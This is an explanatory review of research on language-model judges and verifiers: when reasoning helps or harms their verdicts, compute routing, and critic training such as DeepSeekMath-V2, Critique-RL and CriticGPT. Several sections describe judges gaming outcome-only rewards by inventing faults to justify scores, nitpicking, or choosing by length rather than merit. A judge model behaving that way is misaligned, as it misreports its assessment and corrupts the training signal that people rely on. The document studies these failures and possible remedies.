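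Long reasoning most clearly harmed Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy fell from 96.01% to 85.50% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, and from 91.29% to 79.52% on MATH. Laddha and colleagues report that the new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. The working misled the judge, although the prompt had told it to look only at the final answer. Reasoning therefore made the judge too lenient here, rather than leading it to invent faults.

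A strict role produced the opposite error. When the prompt described Phi-4-mini as a highly critical academic reviewer, its accuracy with long reasoning fell from 87.61% to 75.70% because it rejected more correct answers. With 10 tokens, the same role lowered its accuracy only from 88.22% to 86.86%. Of the five judges in this experiment, three varied more between roles with long reasoning and two varied less.

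Adding rounds of discussion didn't help either. Laddha and colleagues had three copies of Qwen3-4B criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and accuracy fell from 87.81% to 87.04%. When the copies initially disagreed, a copy with the right verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases.

The judge had an answer key, which limits how far these results apply to other judges. For mathematics, it usually saw a full worked solution as well as the final answer. It had to check whether two answers matched, which rarely takes much reasoning. A judge that rewards a policy often has no key and has to work out which response is right. So the experiment shows that reasoning can do harm when there is little to work out, but not that a judge without a key should skip it. Laddha and colleagues leave the study of judging without a key for future work.

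Errors in the labels may also hide some benefits of reasoning. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the five best judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%, whichever setting they used. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the test requires. Since the judges had the answer key, errors in extracting or labelling the answers could also have capped the scores at about the same level, and more reasoning would not fix those errors.

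### The Phi-4 family

Three of the judges are 14-billion-parameter models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family. Phi-4 has no separate reasoning stage, while Phi-4-Reasoning always reasons before it answers and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus had additional reinforcement learning. None of them was trained to judge, so comparing them tests the effect of general training in reasoning.

| Model | Eight tests, 10 tokens | Eight tests, up to 8,192 tokens | Correlation with people on SummEval | Correlation with large models on MT-Bench |
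|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 89.55% | 87.17% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Not run | 88.24% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Not run | 88.75% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Phi-4's quick verdicts are the most accurate, but its lead comes almost entirely from GSM-Plus, where it scored 96.98%, compared with 91.94% for Phi-4-Reasoning and 93.31% for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. The averages in the table give larger tests more weight, and GSM-Plus is one of the largest. On the other seven tests, the three models' simple averages are almost equal, at 89.5%, 89.7% and 89.9%. When Phi-4 also had 8,192 tokens, it was the least accurate of the three across all eight tests.

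The last two columns cover a different skill, scoring open-ended text from 1 to 5. They give rank correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores rank the items identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. All three models could write up to 8,192 tokens in these tests. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning agreed far better than Phi-4 with the scores of two much larger models. It may judge conversations better, or its preferences may just be more like those of large models. On SummEval, where people had scored 1,600 summaries, Phi-4 agreed slightly better with the human scores. Laddha and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with open-ended scoring and adds noise to right-or-wrong verdicts, but the SummEval result doesn't support the claim about open-ended scoring.

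### Judging without an answer key

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about reasoning in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with thinking switched on and off. The models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, seeing each pair in both orders and without an answer key. Thinking raised the 4B model's average accuracy across the four categories from 79.1% to 89.7%.

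Qwen3-4B also took part in the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, so the two sets of results can be compared for a single model.

| Test | Study | Answer key | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | Laddha and colleagues | Yes | 97.74% | 91.59% |
| MATH | Laddha and colleagues | Yes | 93.80% | 92.66% |
| WinoGrande | Laddha and colleagues | Yes | 71.43% | 94.55% |
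| RewardBench, reasoning | Jayarao and colleagues | No | 77.06% | 96.08% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | Jayarao and colleagues | No | 60.09% | 78.78% |
| RewardBench, safety | Jayarao and colleagues | No | 84.19% | 87.70% |

RewardBench's reasoning category consists of mathematics and programming problems. Reasoning therefore lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics when it had the answer key, but raised its accuracy by 19 points on similar material without one. Since the model was the same in both cases, the task is the most likely cause of the difference.

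Another experiment by Jayarao and colleagues supports that explanation. They kept thinking off and gave the 4B judge a reference answer written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its accuracy rose to 85.65% in the reasoning category and 70.34% on difficult chat. These increases were 45% and 55% of the gains from thinking. Evidently, thinking helps partly because the judge produces its own answer to compare with the responses. The team didn't test thinking and a reference together, so it's unclear whether thinking would still help a judge that has a reference.

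Thinking didn't help in every category. It barely changed the 1.7B judge's accuracy on safety, from 71.59% to 71.69%, while a written rubric without thinking raised it to 84.46%. The 4B judge scored 95.34% on safety with the rubric and 87.70% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments depend on following a specific policy, which a rubric states directly. Even with thinking, the smallest judge scored below 50% on safety and difficult chat, which is worse than random guessing.

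The team also tested whether irrelevant details changed the 4B judge's verdicts. When the two responses swapped places, its consistency was 83.4% without thinking and 91.3% with it. When another model had padded the worse response with extra words, the scores were 73.9% and 83.5%. There were small exceptions, such as on difficult chat, where telling the judge who had supposedly written a response affected it slightly more with thinking on. These details differ from the roles that Laddha and colleagues added, which told the judge to adopt another standard, so a judge could become better at ignoring misleading details while also following misleading instructions more thoroughly.

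The two papers also differ widely on how much more computation reasoning takes. Jayarao and colleagues report that the 4B judge used 1.82 times as much computation when thinking, including reading the prompt. Laddha and colleagues estimate that reasoning takes nearly 800 times as much as a quick verdict, but that figure depends on the judge writing all 8,192 tokens and on the prompt taking almost no computation to read.

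Suppose a prompt has 600 tokens and each output token costs four times as much as an input token. Including the prompt, a 10-token verdict then costs 600 + 4 × 10 = 640 units, and a 500-token critique costs 600 + 4 × 500 = 2,600. The critique is 50 times as long but costs only about four times as much.

The gain from extra computation depends on how it is used. When Jayarao and colleagues combined several verdicts from the 4B judge with thinking turned off, using three times as much computation as a single verdict, average accuracy rose by only 0.9 points.

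### Reasoning only where it is likely to help

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, looked for a way to decide when a judge should think before giving a verdict. They compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. Thinking improved accuracy most, relative to the extra computation it required, in mathematics and programming. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Larger models gained less because their verdicts without thinking were already better.

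The team's examples suggest three patterns. Reasoning helps when the judge has to check something explicitly, such as the steps of a proof or the behaviour of a program. It is redundant when the better response is obvious, as with many short factual questions, because the judge usually chooses the same response with or without reasoning. It makes the judgment worse when it brings in considerations unrelated to the request. The examples were selected, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

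The increase in token use from thinking also varied by dataset. For the 4B judge, thinking used 11.2 times as many tokens as a direct verdict on pairs from Magpie Ultra, a collection of synthetic instructions. The ratio was 3.4 on WildGuardMix, which covers safety, and 4.7 on OffsetBias, which contains pairs designed to expose judges' biases.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router called RACER, a small model that reads a numerical representation of the request and both responses and decides whether the judge should think. Its basic aim is

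$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le C$$

Here $\pi$ is the routing rule, $r$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the cost, and $C$ is the budget, with a quick verdict costing 1. Apart from a term that keeps some randomness in the choice, the best rule is to think about a pair when

$$g > \lambda k$$

where $g$ is the expected gain in accuracy from thinking, $k$ is its extra cost, and $\lambda$ is a price that rises when the budget is tight. A pair on which thinking is likely to spoil the verdict has a negative $g$, so the rule chooses a quick verdict at any budget.

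A router can exceed its compute budget when it meets new kinds of requests. Suppose judging a pair takes 1 unit of compute without thinking and 3.4 with it, and the budget is an average of 2 units per pair. A router that chose pairs at random could use thinking for 42% of them, since 1 + 0.42 × 2.4 is about 2. If it kept the same share on data where thinking takes 4.7 units, its average would be 1 + 0.42 × 3.7, or about 2.6. RACER guards against this during training by giving more weight to compute-heavy examples when it estimates compute use, and to wrong verdicts when it estimates accuracy.

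On new pairs from the same sources as its training data, RACER matched and often exceeded the accuracy of a judge that always thinks, using roughly half the compute. If thinking never turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, no router could be more accurate than always thinking. RACER's higher accuracy is therefore evidence that $d$ is above zero and that the router can partly predict when thinking will do harm. On the three benchmarks, which were new to it, RACER averaged 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% with the three sizes of judge and a budget of 4. The best competing router was 0.6 to 1.1 points behind.

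In a test of RACER's settings with the 4B judge, accuracy rose from about 85.5% with a budget of 2 to 86.7% with a budget of 3. The extra reasoning at a budget of 4 brought no further improvement.

### Giving a trained judge more room to think

Only the Reward Reasoning Model experiment tests how the length of reasoning affects the accuracy of judges trained by reinforcement learning to judge. The team tested judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on RewardBench, with different limits on the length of their thinking. If a judge reached the limit, the team stopped its thinking and allowed it another 100 tokens to give a verdict, because the 32B judge had never needed more than that after it finished thinking. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports that higher limits consistently improved accuracy at all three sizes.

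This is good evidence that much of the judges' reasoning is useful, at least on average. But the experiment only tests the effect of cutting that reasoning short, so it doesn't show that making judges think for longer than they normally would improves their verdicts. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens doesn't change a critique that would end by itself after 600. The judges were also allowed to finish during training, so they weren't trained to give verdicts after being interrupted. A judge trained to be brief might do better with the same small number of tokens.

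DirectJudge, the control that gives a verdict without reasoning, avoids this problem because it was tested the way it was trained. The earlier comparison of the 7B judges showed a large gain in the reasoning category and a loss on safety. The 32B judges differ less overall.

| RewardBench category | DirectJudge, 32B | Reward Reasoning Model, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Difficult chat | 85.1 | 81.1 |
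| Safety | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 90.4 | 91.2 |

The reasoning judge scores 7.4 points higher than DirectJudge on reasoning problems but 4 points lower on difficult chat, where Jayarao and colleagues had found that thinking helped a lot. Their non-thinking judge had not been trained to judge, whereas DirectJudge was trained on the same pairs as the reasoning judge. Training on direct verdicts may teach a model to recognise the better chat response without writing out its reasons. If so, a comparison with an untrained non-thinking judge could overstate how much a trained judge needs to write a critique. DirectJudge and the reasoning judge were trained separately, so the lower chat score doesn't prove that reasoning made any particular verdict wrong.

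Taking a majority vote over 16 critiques of each pair, instead of relying on one, modestly raised the overall score, from 82.2 to 84.8 for the 7B judge and from 91.2 to 91.9 for the 32B judge. The 32B judge gained about as much from this as reasoning had improved its score over DirectJudge's.

### When a judge runs out of tokens

A token limit can lower a judge's measured accuracy even when its reasoning is sound. One judge from 2026 fell from 88.3 to 83.7 on JudgeBench under a limit of 4,096 tokens, because the limit cut off some of its outputs before they reached a verdict. If those outputs were scored as wrong but would otherwise have been right as often as the rest, cutting off about 5% of all outputs would explain the whole drop. The lower score is weak evidence of whether the critiques were too long to be useful, since the judge might have gone on to give the right answer.

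When a missing verdict counts as wrong, the measured accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = f \times a$$

where $f$ is the share of outputs with a readable verdict and $a$ is the accuracy of those verdicts. In the long setting used by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B gave a readable verdict in 95.31% of cases and scored 76.37%, so about 80.1% of its readable verdicts were right. Some of the missing verdicts may have come from bad formatting rather than the limit. The strongest judges in that experiment almost always gave a readable verdict, so truncation can't explain why their accuracy fell on mathematics.

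Leaving out the unfinished outputs would create a different bias. Judges tend to write more about hard pairs, so the remaining items would be easier than the full test. A judge that often ran out of tokens could then appear more accurate than one that always finished. Reserving tokens for the verdict, as in the Reward Reasoning Model test, keeps every item in the comparison, although some verdicts are based on unfinished reasoning. If the share of unfinished outputs were reported alongside accuracy, readers could tell whether a judge reached wrong verdicts or ran out of tokens.

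## Whether training makes judges find faults that are not there

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake. A judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect can reject a sound answer, which is a false alarm, or accept a flawed one, which is a miss. If a share $s$ of the answers is sound, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - sF - (1-s)M$$

where $F$ is the false alarm rate on sound answers and $M$ the miss rate on flawed ones. Suppose half of the answers are sound, and training changes a judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 15% and its miss rate from 45% to 15%. Accuracy rises from 75% to 85% even though false alarms have tripled. The accuracy gains reported for trained judges therefore don't rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning makes judges too suspicious.

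If training made a judge too doubtful, the judge would find faults in sound responses more often, do more checking after settling on a verdict, or raise more trivial objections, such as complaints about the layout of a correct proof. Testing for any of these requires comparing the same model before and after training, with the same prompt, because Laddha and colleagues made Phi-4-mini reject more correct answers just by giving it a strict prompt.

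An outcome-only reward discourages false alarms in the verdict, since a judge that rejects a sound answer loses the reward. Unbalanced training data can weaken this effect. If 80% of the training answers are flawed, a judge that can't tell whether an answer is sound does best by rejecting it. If most are sound, the judge may learn to approve nearly everything. The reward does less to discourage false alarms in the critique, because it doesn't depend on the critique's content. A pairwise judge could invent a fault in each response and still earn full reward for choosing the better one.

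### The right score for an invented reason

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a verifier, a judge trained to assess mathematical proofs. The verifier reads a mathematical problem and a proof without a reference solution, then summarises any faults it finds and scores the proof. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

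The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write and refine proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. It then trained the verifier with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score, $s$ the mathematician's score, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the fourth step of a proof assumes the result it is meant to prove, so the correct score is 0. A judge that gives this score earns the full reward whether it finds the circular step or overlooks it and falsely claims that the second step divides by zero. Shao and colleagues identify this as a critical weakness of the reward. It applies to flawed proofs. On a sound proof, lowering the score to 0.5 because of an invented fault halves the reward, and lowering it to 0 removes the reward entirely.

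The scoring formula may also encourage verifiers to invent minor errors, though this is an inference from the arithmetic and not a result in the paper. Suppose a verifier assigns a proof a 45% chance of being sound, a 15% chance of having a minor error and a 40% chance of having a fatal one. The expected reward is 0.525 for a score of 1, 0.575 for 0.5 and 0.475 for 0. A score of 0.5 therefore has the highest expected reward, although a minor error is the least likely case, and the verifier then has to name a minor error to justify the score.

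To check the named faults, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier. Mathematicians first rated the verifier's analyses according to whether the faults existed and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings by reinforcement learning, and its own rating then became part of the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

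Because the reward terms are multiplied, an analysis with the right score and an invented fault can receive zero reward. The extra term also lets the verifier learn from proofs that it already scores correctly. If eight analyses of a proof all give the right score, the original reward produces no update under GRPO. With the extra term, if the meta-verifier gives 1 to the four analyses that name the real fault and 0 to the four that don't, their advantages become +1 and −1, respectively.

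On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so a test of scores alone would not have shown the improvement. However, the meta-verifier used in training also rated the quality of these analyses, so the verifier may have partly learned what the meta-verifier accepts. Ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

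The figure of 0.85 doesn't measure how common invented faults were. With ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1, it could mean that 15% of the analyses were worthless or that 30% were partly justified, and an analysis also gets a lower rating if it cites a real fault that doesn't justify the score. The experiment compares two forms of judge training. It shows that rewarding judges for their scores didn't prevent invented faults, but these faults may have been just as common before any reinforcement learning.

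Shao and colleagues found that models trained on problems with checkable final answers often accepted proofs with obvious errors. Their proof-writing model also tended to approve its own proof when it wrote and assessed it in the same output, even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. These models were not trained as judges, but their behavior is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models suspicious in general.

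Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when a judge checks the same proof many times. If each analysis has a 5% chance of inventing a fault in a sound proof, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 64 analyses is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

Shao and colleagues needed repeated checks to label new proofs automatically, because a single analysis could miss a subtle error. They kept a reported fault only if most of several meta-verifier assessments confirmed it, and gave a proof a low label only if enough analyses were confirmed. If no analysis found a legitimate fault, the proof received a label of 1. The team discarded the remaining cases or sent them to mathematicians.

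The final system also searched for proofs that passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and it found them for the problems it fully solved. Mathematicians assessed the highest-scoring proofs. If each check had a 5% false alarm rate, a sound proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. The passes therefore suggest that false alarms were rare on these proofs, but the search had revised and selected them for high scores, so they may have been unusually easy to approve.

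### How the reward changes a critic's threshold for objecting

Whether a critic becomes too suspicious can depend on the reward, as Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found with models that criticise mathematical solutions. In their setup, an actor model answers a question, a critic judges the answer and gives feedback, and the actor revises it. Only the critic learns. The team first tried three indirect rewards, which depend on the actor's revision:

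- The refinement reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The difference reward subtracts the correctness of the original answer from that of the revision.
- The correction reward is 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

For any given answer, the difference reward equals the refinement reward minus a constant, so the two would have the same effect in training that compares critiques of the same answer. The correction reward, by contrast, is five times as large for fixing a wrong answer as for preserving a right one.

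A made-up example shows how this changes the critic's best strategy. Suppose an objection makes the actor spoil 60% of right answers and fix 30% of wrong ones, while the actor keeps any answer that the critic approves. If the critic puts the chance that an answer is wrong at $q$, objecting pays under the refinement reward when

$$0.3q > 0.6(1-q), \quad \text{so} \quad q > 0.67$$

Under the correction reward, a spoiled answer costs only 0.2, so objecting pays when

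$$0.3q > 0.2 \times 0.6(1-q), \quad \text{so} \quad q > 0.29$$

If a critic is rewarded directly for a correct verdict, the threshold for objecting is a 0.5 probability that the answer is wrong. With the same probability estimate, the critic could object under one of the three rewards but not under another.

The results for a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fit this pattern. With the refinement and difference rewards, the critic became too conservative, protecting right answers but not fixing many more of the wrong ones. With the correction reward, it fixed more wrong answers but was worse at preserving right ones. Xi and colleagues also measured the accuracy of its verdicts separately on right and wrong answers, and found that each of these indirect rewards improved one and reduced the other.

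The aggressive critic is the clearest case here of reinforcement learning increasing a judge's doubt. But its reward depended on another model's revisions and favoured corrections, so the result doesn't carry over to judges with an outcome-only reward. *Critique-RL* tests that kind of reward too, in the first of its two training stages:

$$r_{\text{dis}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the critic's verdict matches the answer's true correctness} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

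With this reward, the critic's accuracy rose on both right and wrong answers. The rise on right answers directly shows that the critic raised fewer false alarms as training went on. Across the different rewards, accuracy was roughly 85% to 95% on right answers and 55% to 70% on wrong ones, so these critics missed errors far more often than they rejected right answers.

The second stage adds the refinement reward, to make the feedback more useful, and keeps two safeguards for the verdicts. The critic now maximises

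$$r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2 D_{\text{KL}}$$

where the last term penalises drift from the critic that came out of the first stage. The table gives the accuracy of the 3B critic's verdicts on three sets of mathematics problems. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that use indirect rewards.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 66.5% | 76.3% | 62.0% |
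| Retroformer | 65.1% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 76.7% | 62.2% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 82.8% | 87.4% | 69.9% |

The direct reward accounts for much of the difference. After the first stage alone, verdict accuracy was 78.7% on MATH and 68.2% on AQuA. When Xi and colleagues ran the second stage without its safeguards, accuracy on AQuA dropped to 61.6%, about where it had been before reinforcement learning. With the safeguards, it rose to 69.9%. With the critic's help, the actor's accuracy on MATH rose from 36.9% to 48.6%.

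These measurements cover verdicts on mathematics answers that a program can check. They don't show whether the critic named the real error when it correctly rejected an answer, which DeepSeek's original reward also didn't check.

### Catching more bugs and inventing more

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from OpenAI, did measure the content of critiques. It describes the training of CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that comments on code. CriticGPT gives no verdict, so its training couldn't rely on an outcome-only reward. Instead, human contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, described each bug, and compared critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

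The contractors also rated whether each critique caught the known bug, whether it missed a serious problem, and whether it contained an invented bug or a nitpick (a trivial objection). Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but were also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs. Models that invented bugs more often also tended to catch more real ones.

A critic that writes more comments per critique can catch the serious bug more often and also invent bugs more often, even if each comment is as accurate as before. Suppose each comment has a 30% chance of identifying the serious bug and a 25% chance of describing one that doesn't exist, independently of the other comments. A critique with two comments then catches the serious bug 51% of the time and describes a nonexistent one 44% of the time. With four comments, the figures are 76% and 68%.

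McAleese and colleagues used a search to control this trade-off. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours more thorough critiques, but with more spurious claims. The team couldn't say which balance would produce the best training data, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

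CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than those of ChatGPT prompted for the same task, even though both models began from the same checkpoint. At the midpoint of the lengths sampled during the search, ChatGPT's critiques highlighted about six passages, compared with about four for CriticGPT's. Without the search, CriticGPT made more precise claims than ChatGPT but sometimes missed more problems. The production version of ChatGPT had received more training, so the team also trained a version with a similar amount of computation to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT was both more precise and more thorough than that version on naturally occurring bugs.

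So training a model to criticise doesn't have to increase unfounded criticism, even though most of the training examples here contained an inserted bug, which might have taught the critic to expect one everywhere. However, the contractors had instructions to prefer accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks, so the reward discouraged invented faults in a way that an outcome-only reward doesn't. The study also compared two models with different training rather than one model before and after training.

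The team still called the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks "quite high", and it was higher than in critiques written by people. Another experiment used ChatGPT training responses that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of them, a person reviewed the response alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. The other criticisms may have been invented, trivial, or valid but minor. Second raters who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of responses that had been called flawless.

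False alarms also affect whether people use a critic. In a post about a later code-review agent, OpenAI says it accepted catching a slightly smaller share of bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk by one of CriticGPT's creators, reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to OpenAI's internal reviewer were positive. That supports the choice in practice, but a positive reaction doesn't confirm that the reported bug exists.

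### Checking after the answer has appeared

Evidence that reinforcement learning increases redundant checking comes from a model that solved problems rather than acting as a judge. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only the correctness and format of its answers. For each output, a program searched the reasoning sentence by sentence for the earliest point at which it could extract the correct answer. The team then counted words associated with checking and verification before and after that point.

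Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose during training, and the model used checking words more often both before and after the correct answer appeared. Checking may have helped the model reach that answer, but once the answer had appeared, further checking could at best confirm it.

Wei and colleagues attribute the increase to credit assignment, since GRPO gives the sentences after the right answer the same positive advantage as those before it. This alone wouldn't increase checking, because wrong outputs that contain repeated checks receive negative advantages. For checking to grow, it has to be more common in right outputs than in wrong ones for the same problem. Training then favours it even if it never helped. Wei and colleagues found a small imbalance of this kind early in training, when right outputs repeated their final answer slightly more often than wrong ones.

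The number of checking words could rise simply because outputs become longer. A later check may also be reasonable, because the model isn't told when it has reached the right answer. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the point where the right answer first appears as a boundary for measurement and don't assume that everything after it is useless.

Their remedy, dynamic rollout editing, keeps the reasoning in these outputs up to a point from which the model can complete the right answer, removes the later thinking, and has the model write a new final response. An edited output that is still right scores 1, an unedited right output scores 0, and a wrong one scores −1. The method excludes the opening that the original shares with the edit from the update, so training discourages the extra thinking but not the steps that produced the answer. The paper reports shorter reasoning with task performance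 preserved in mathematics, science and programming.

The same credit problem could occur in a judge that finds the decisive error and then keeps looking for others. It would be harder to measure, because a pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts. Half of its first guesses would be right by chance, so a right first verdict wouldn't show that the judge had settled on it. A researcher could stop the critique after each sentence, ask for a verdict several times, and look for the point after which the verdict no longer changes.

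### Attention spread over too many criteria

A judge can also write too much about minor matters because it tries to assess everything at once. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this judgment diffusion and propose a two-pass judge, Branch-and-Rethink, to reduce it. They compared their judge with the 32B Reward Reasoning Model on samples of 100 items from the subsets of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests sensitivity to subtle errors. GPT-4o assigned every sentence of each critique to a criterion, such as factual accuracy or clarity, and the team calculated each criterion's share of the tokens.

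On programming tasks, the Reward Reasoning Model spent about 25% of its tokens on whether the code worked. Branch-and-Rethink, a two-pass judge, spent over 75% on that criterion and computational precision combined. The percentages cover different sets of criteria, so they exaggerate the contrast. Branch-and-Rethink was also instructed to choose a few criteria from a list, so much of its concentration came directly from the prompt. Neither judge's critiques were compared with those of its starting model, so the measurement doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the Reward Reasoning Model to spread its tokens across more criteria.

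In the first pass, Branch-and-Rethink selects one to three criteria and lists critical issues in each response, with the option of reporting none. In the second, it reconsiders those issues by priority, which for a factual or technical task means correctness first, then method, then presentation. It then names the better response. Jiao and colleagues trained both passes with GRPO and gave each the same reward, based on the final verdict, with a heavy penalty for breaking the required format.

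To test the design, they trained versions of the judge with some parts removed. The table gives accuracy for the 14B judge. RMB is a benchmark covering 49 kinds of real-world request.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full judge | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| First pass only | 90.9 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 81.7 |
| Two passes, no selected criteria | 91.3 | 84.4 | 71.9 | 82.5 |
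| Both steps merged into one pass | 91.3 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 83.3 |

The judge lost the most accuracy without its second pass. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the judge giving too much weight to small flaws from the first pass, because it never considered how much they mattered overall. That would be excessive doubt, but accuracy alone can't confirm the explanation. A second pass without selected criteria scored lower on average than the merged single pass, so a second pass helped only when the judge had something specific to reconsider. The 8B judges ranked in the same order, with averages of 82.6 for the full version, 81.6 for the merged pass, 81.3 without selected criteria and 80.0 with only the first pass.

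Jiao and colleagues trained 14B versions of the judge with one, two, three and four passes, and accuracy on all three benchmarks peaked at two. They hypothesize that later passes led the judge to invent subtle errors or lose track of the original request. Longer sequences may also have been harder to train. Counting invented errors after each pass would distinguish these explanations.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to identify a trivial objection. A user asks for a C++ function that removes numbers containing even digits and sorts the rest. Both responses contain the same working logic, and the judge finds no critical issue in either on its first pass. In its final verdict, it favours the response with an active test program because the other's is commented out. The user asked only for the function, so the difference is minor at most. But a pairwise judge has to choose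 one response, and a trivial difference may be its only basis for choosing.

### The missing before-and-after comparison

None of the works discussed here measures invented or trivial faults in a judge's critiques before and after outcome-only training. *Critique-RL* tracks false alarms in verdicts, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* rates critiques under two rewards. The claim that such training teaches judges to invent faults is therefore untested, though the available evidence on verdicts suggests the opposite.

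Researchers could test this directly by saving copies of one judge throughout training and having each copy critique the same responses, some sound and some with a known flaw. People who don't know which copy wrote a critique would mark each criticism as serious, trivial or invented. They would need to count invented faults both per critique and per claim, since a judge that makes twice as many claims can invent twice as many faults without each claim being less reliable. A test with only sound responses would miss cases where the judge rejects a flawed response for an invented reason.

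To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 680 sound responses per copy if the two samples are independent. A second model trained for the same number of steps on mathematical problems would help separate the effects of judge training from those of reinforcement learning in general.

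## How a judge can earn its reward without sound reasoning

A judge rewarded only for its final verdict can earn that reward by checking the responses carefully, by guessing, or by applying a rule of thumb such as preferring the longer one. Models trained on mathematics are often rewarded only for the final answer too, but a wrong derivation rarely ends in the right number. Pairwise judging has only two possible verdicts, so flawed reasoning can easily reach the right one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes an outcome-only reward inadequate for pairwise judging.

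Suppose a judge understands 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40. On average, it will judge 80 pairs correctly, a quarter of them by luck. If a model solves 60 of 100 competition problems and answers each of the rest with a random whole number from 0 to 999, it will get an average of 0.04 more right by luck, which is less than one in a thousand of its correct answers.

Developers of models that solve math problems usually remove multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from the training data, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer itself. They can't do this for a pairwise judge, because its task is to choose between two responses. Asking the judge for scores doesn't help much if the reward depends only on which score is higher, as it does for the pointwise version of J1, because random scores still put two responses in the right order about half the time.

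### Lucky guesses and useful cues

When a judge guesses the right verdict, training rewards everything in its critique, including any fault it invented. But if invented faults have no connection with the label, a critique that contains one is as likely to reach the wrong verdict as the right one. Over many pairs the rewards and penalties cancel, so training makes the judge neither more nor less likely to invent such faults.

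The effects of following a cue don't cancel in this way. A cue is a feature, such as length, formatting or position, that agrees with the label more than half the time without being the reason for it. Suppose a judge writes eight critiques of one pair. In four it chooses the longer response, and in the other four it chooses at random and is right twice. If the longer response is better, six of the eight critiques are right. Each right critique gets an advantage of +0.577 and each wrong one −1.732, as in the earlier GRPO example, so the four that chose by length get +2.31 in total and the four random ones get −2.31. If the longer response is worse, the two totals switch signs, but this happens less than half the time when length is a cue.

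If the longer response is better in a share $q$ of pairs, the average total for choosing by length is therefore

$$2.31\,(2q - 1)$$

This is zero when $q$ is 0.5 and +0.46 when $q$ is 0.6. With enough data, even a weak cue can be distinguished from luck. The share of right verdicts among $n$ random guesses has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 pairs and 0.5 points for 10,000. A cue that is right 55% of the time is therefore one standard deviation above chance with 100 pairs and ten with 10,000.

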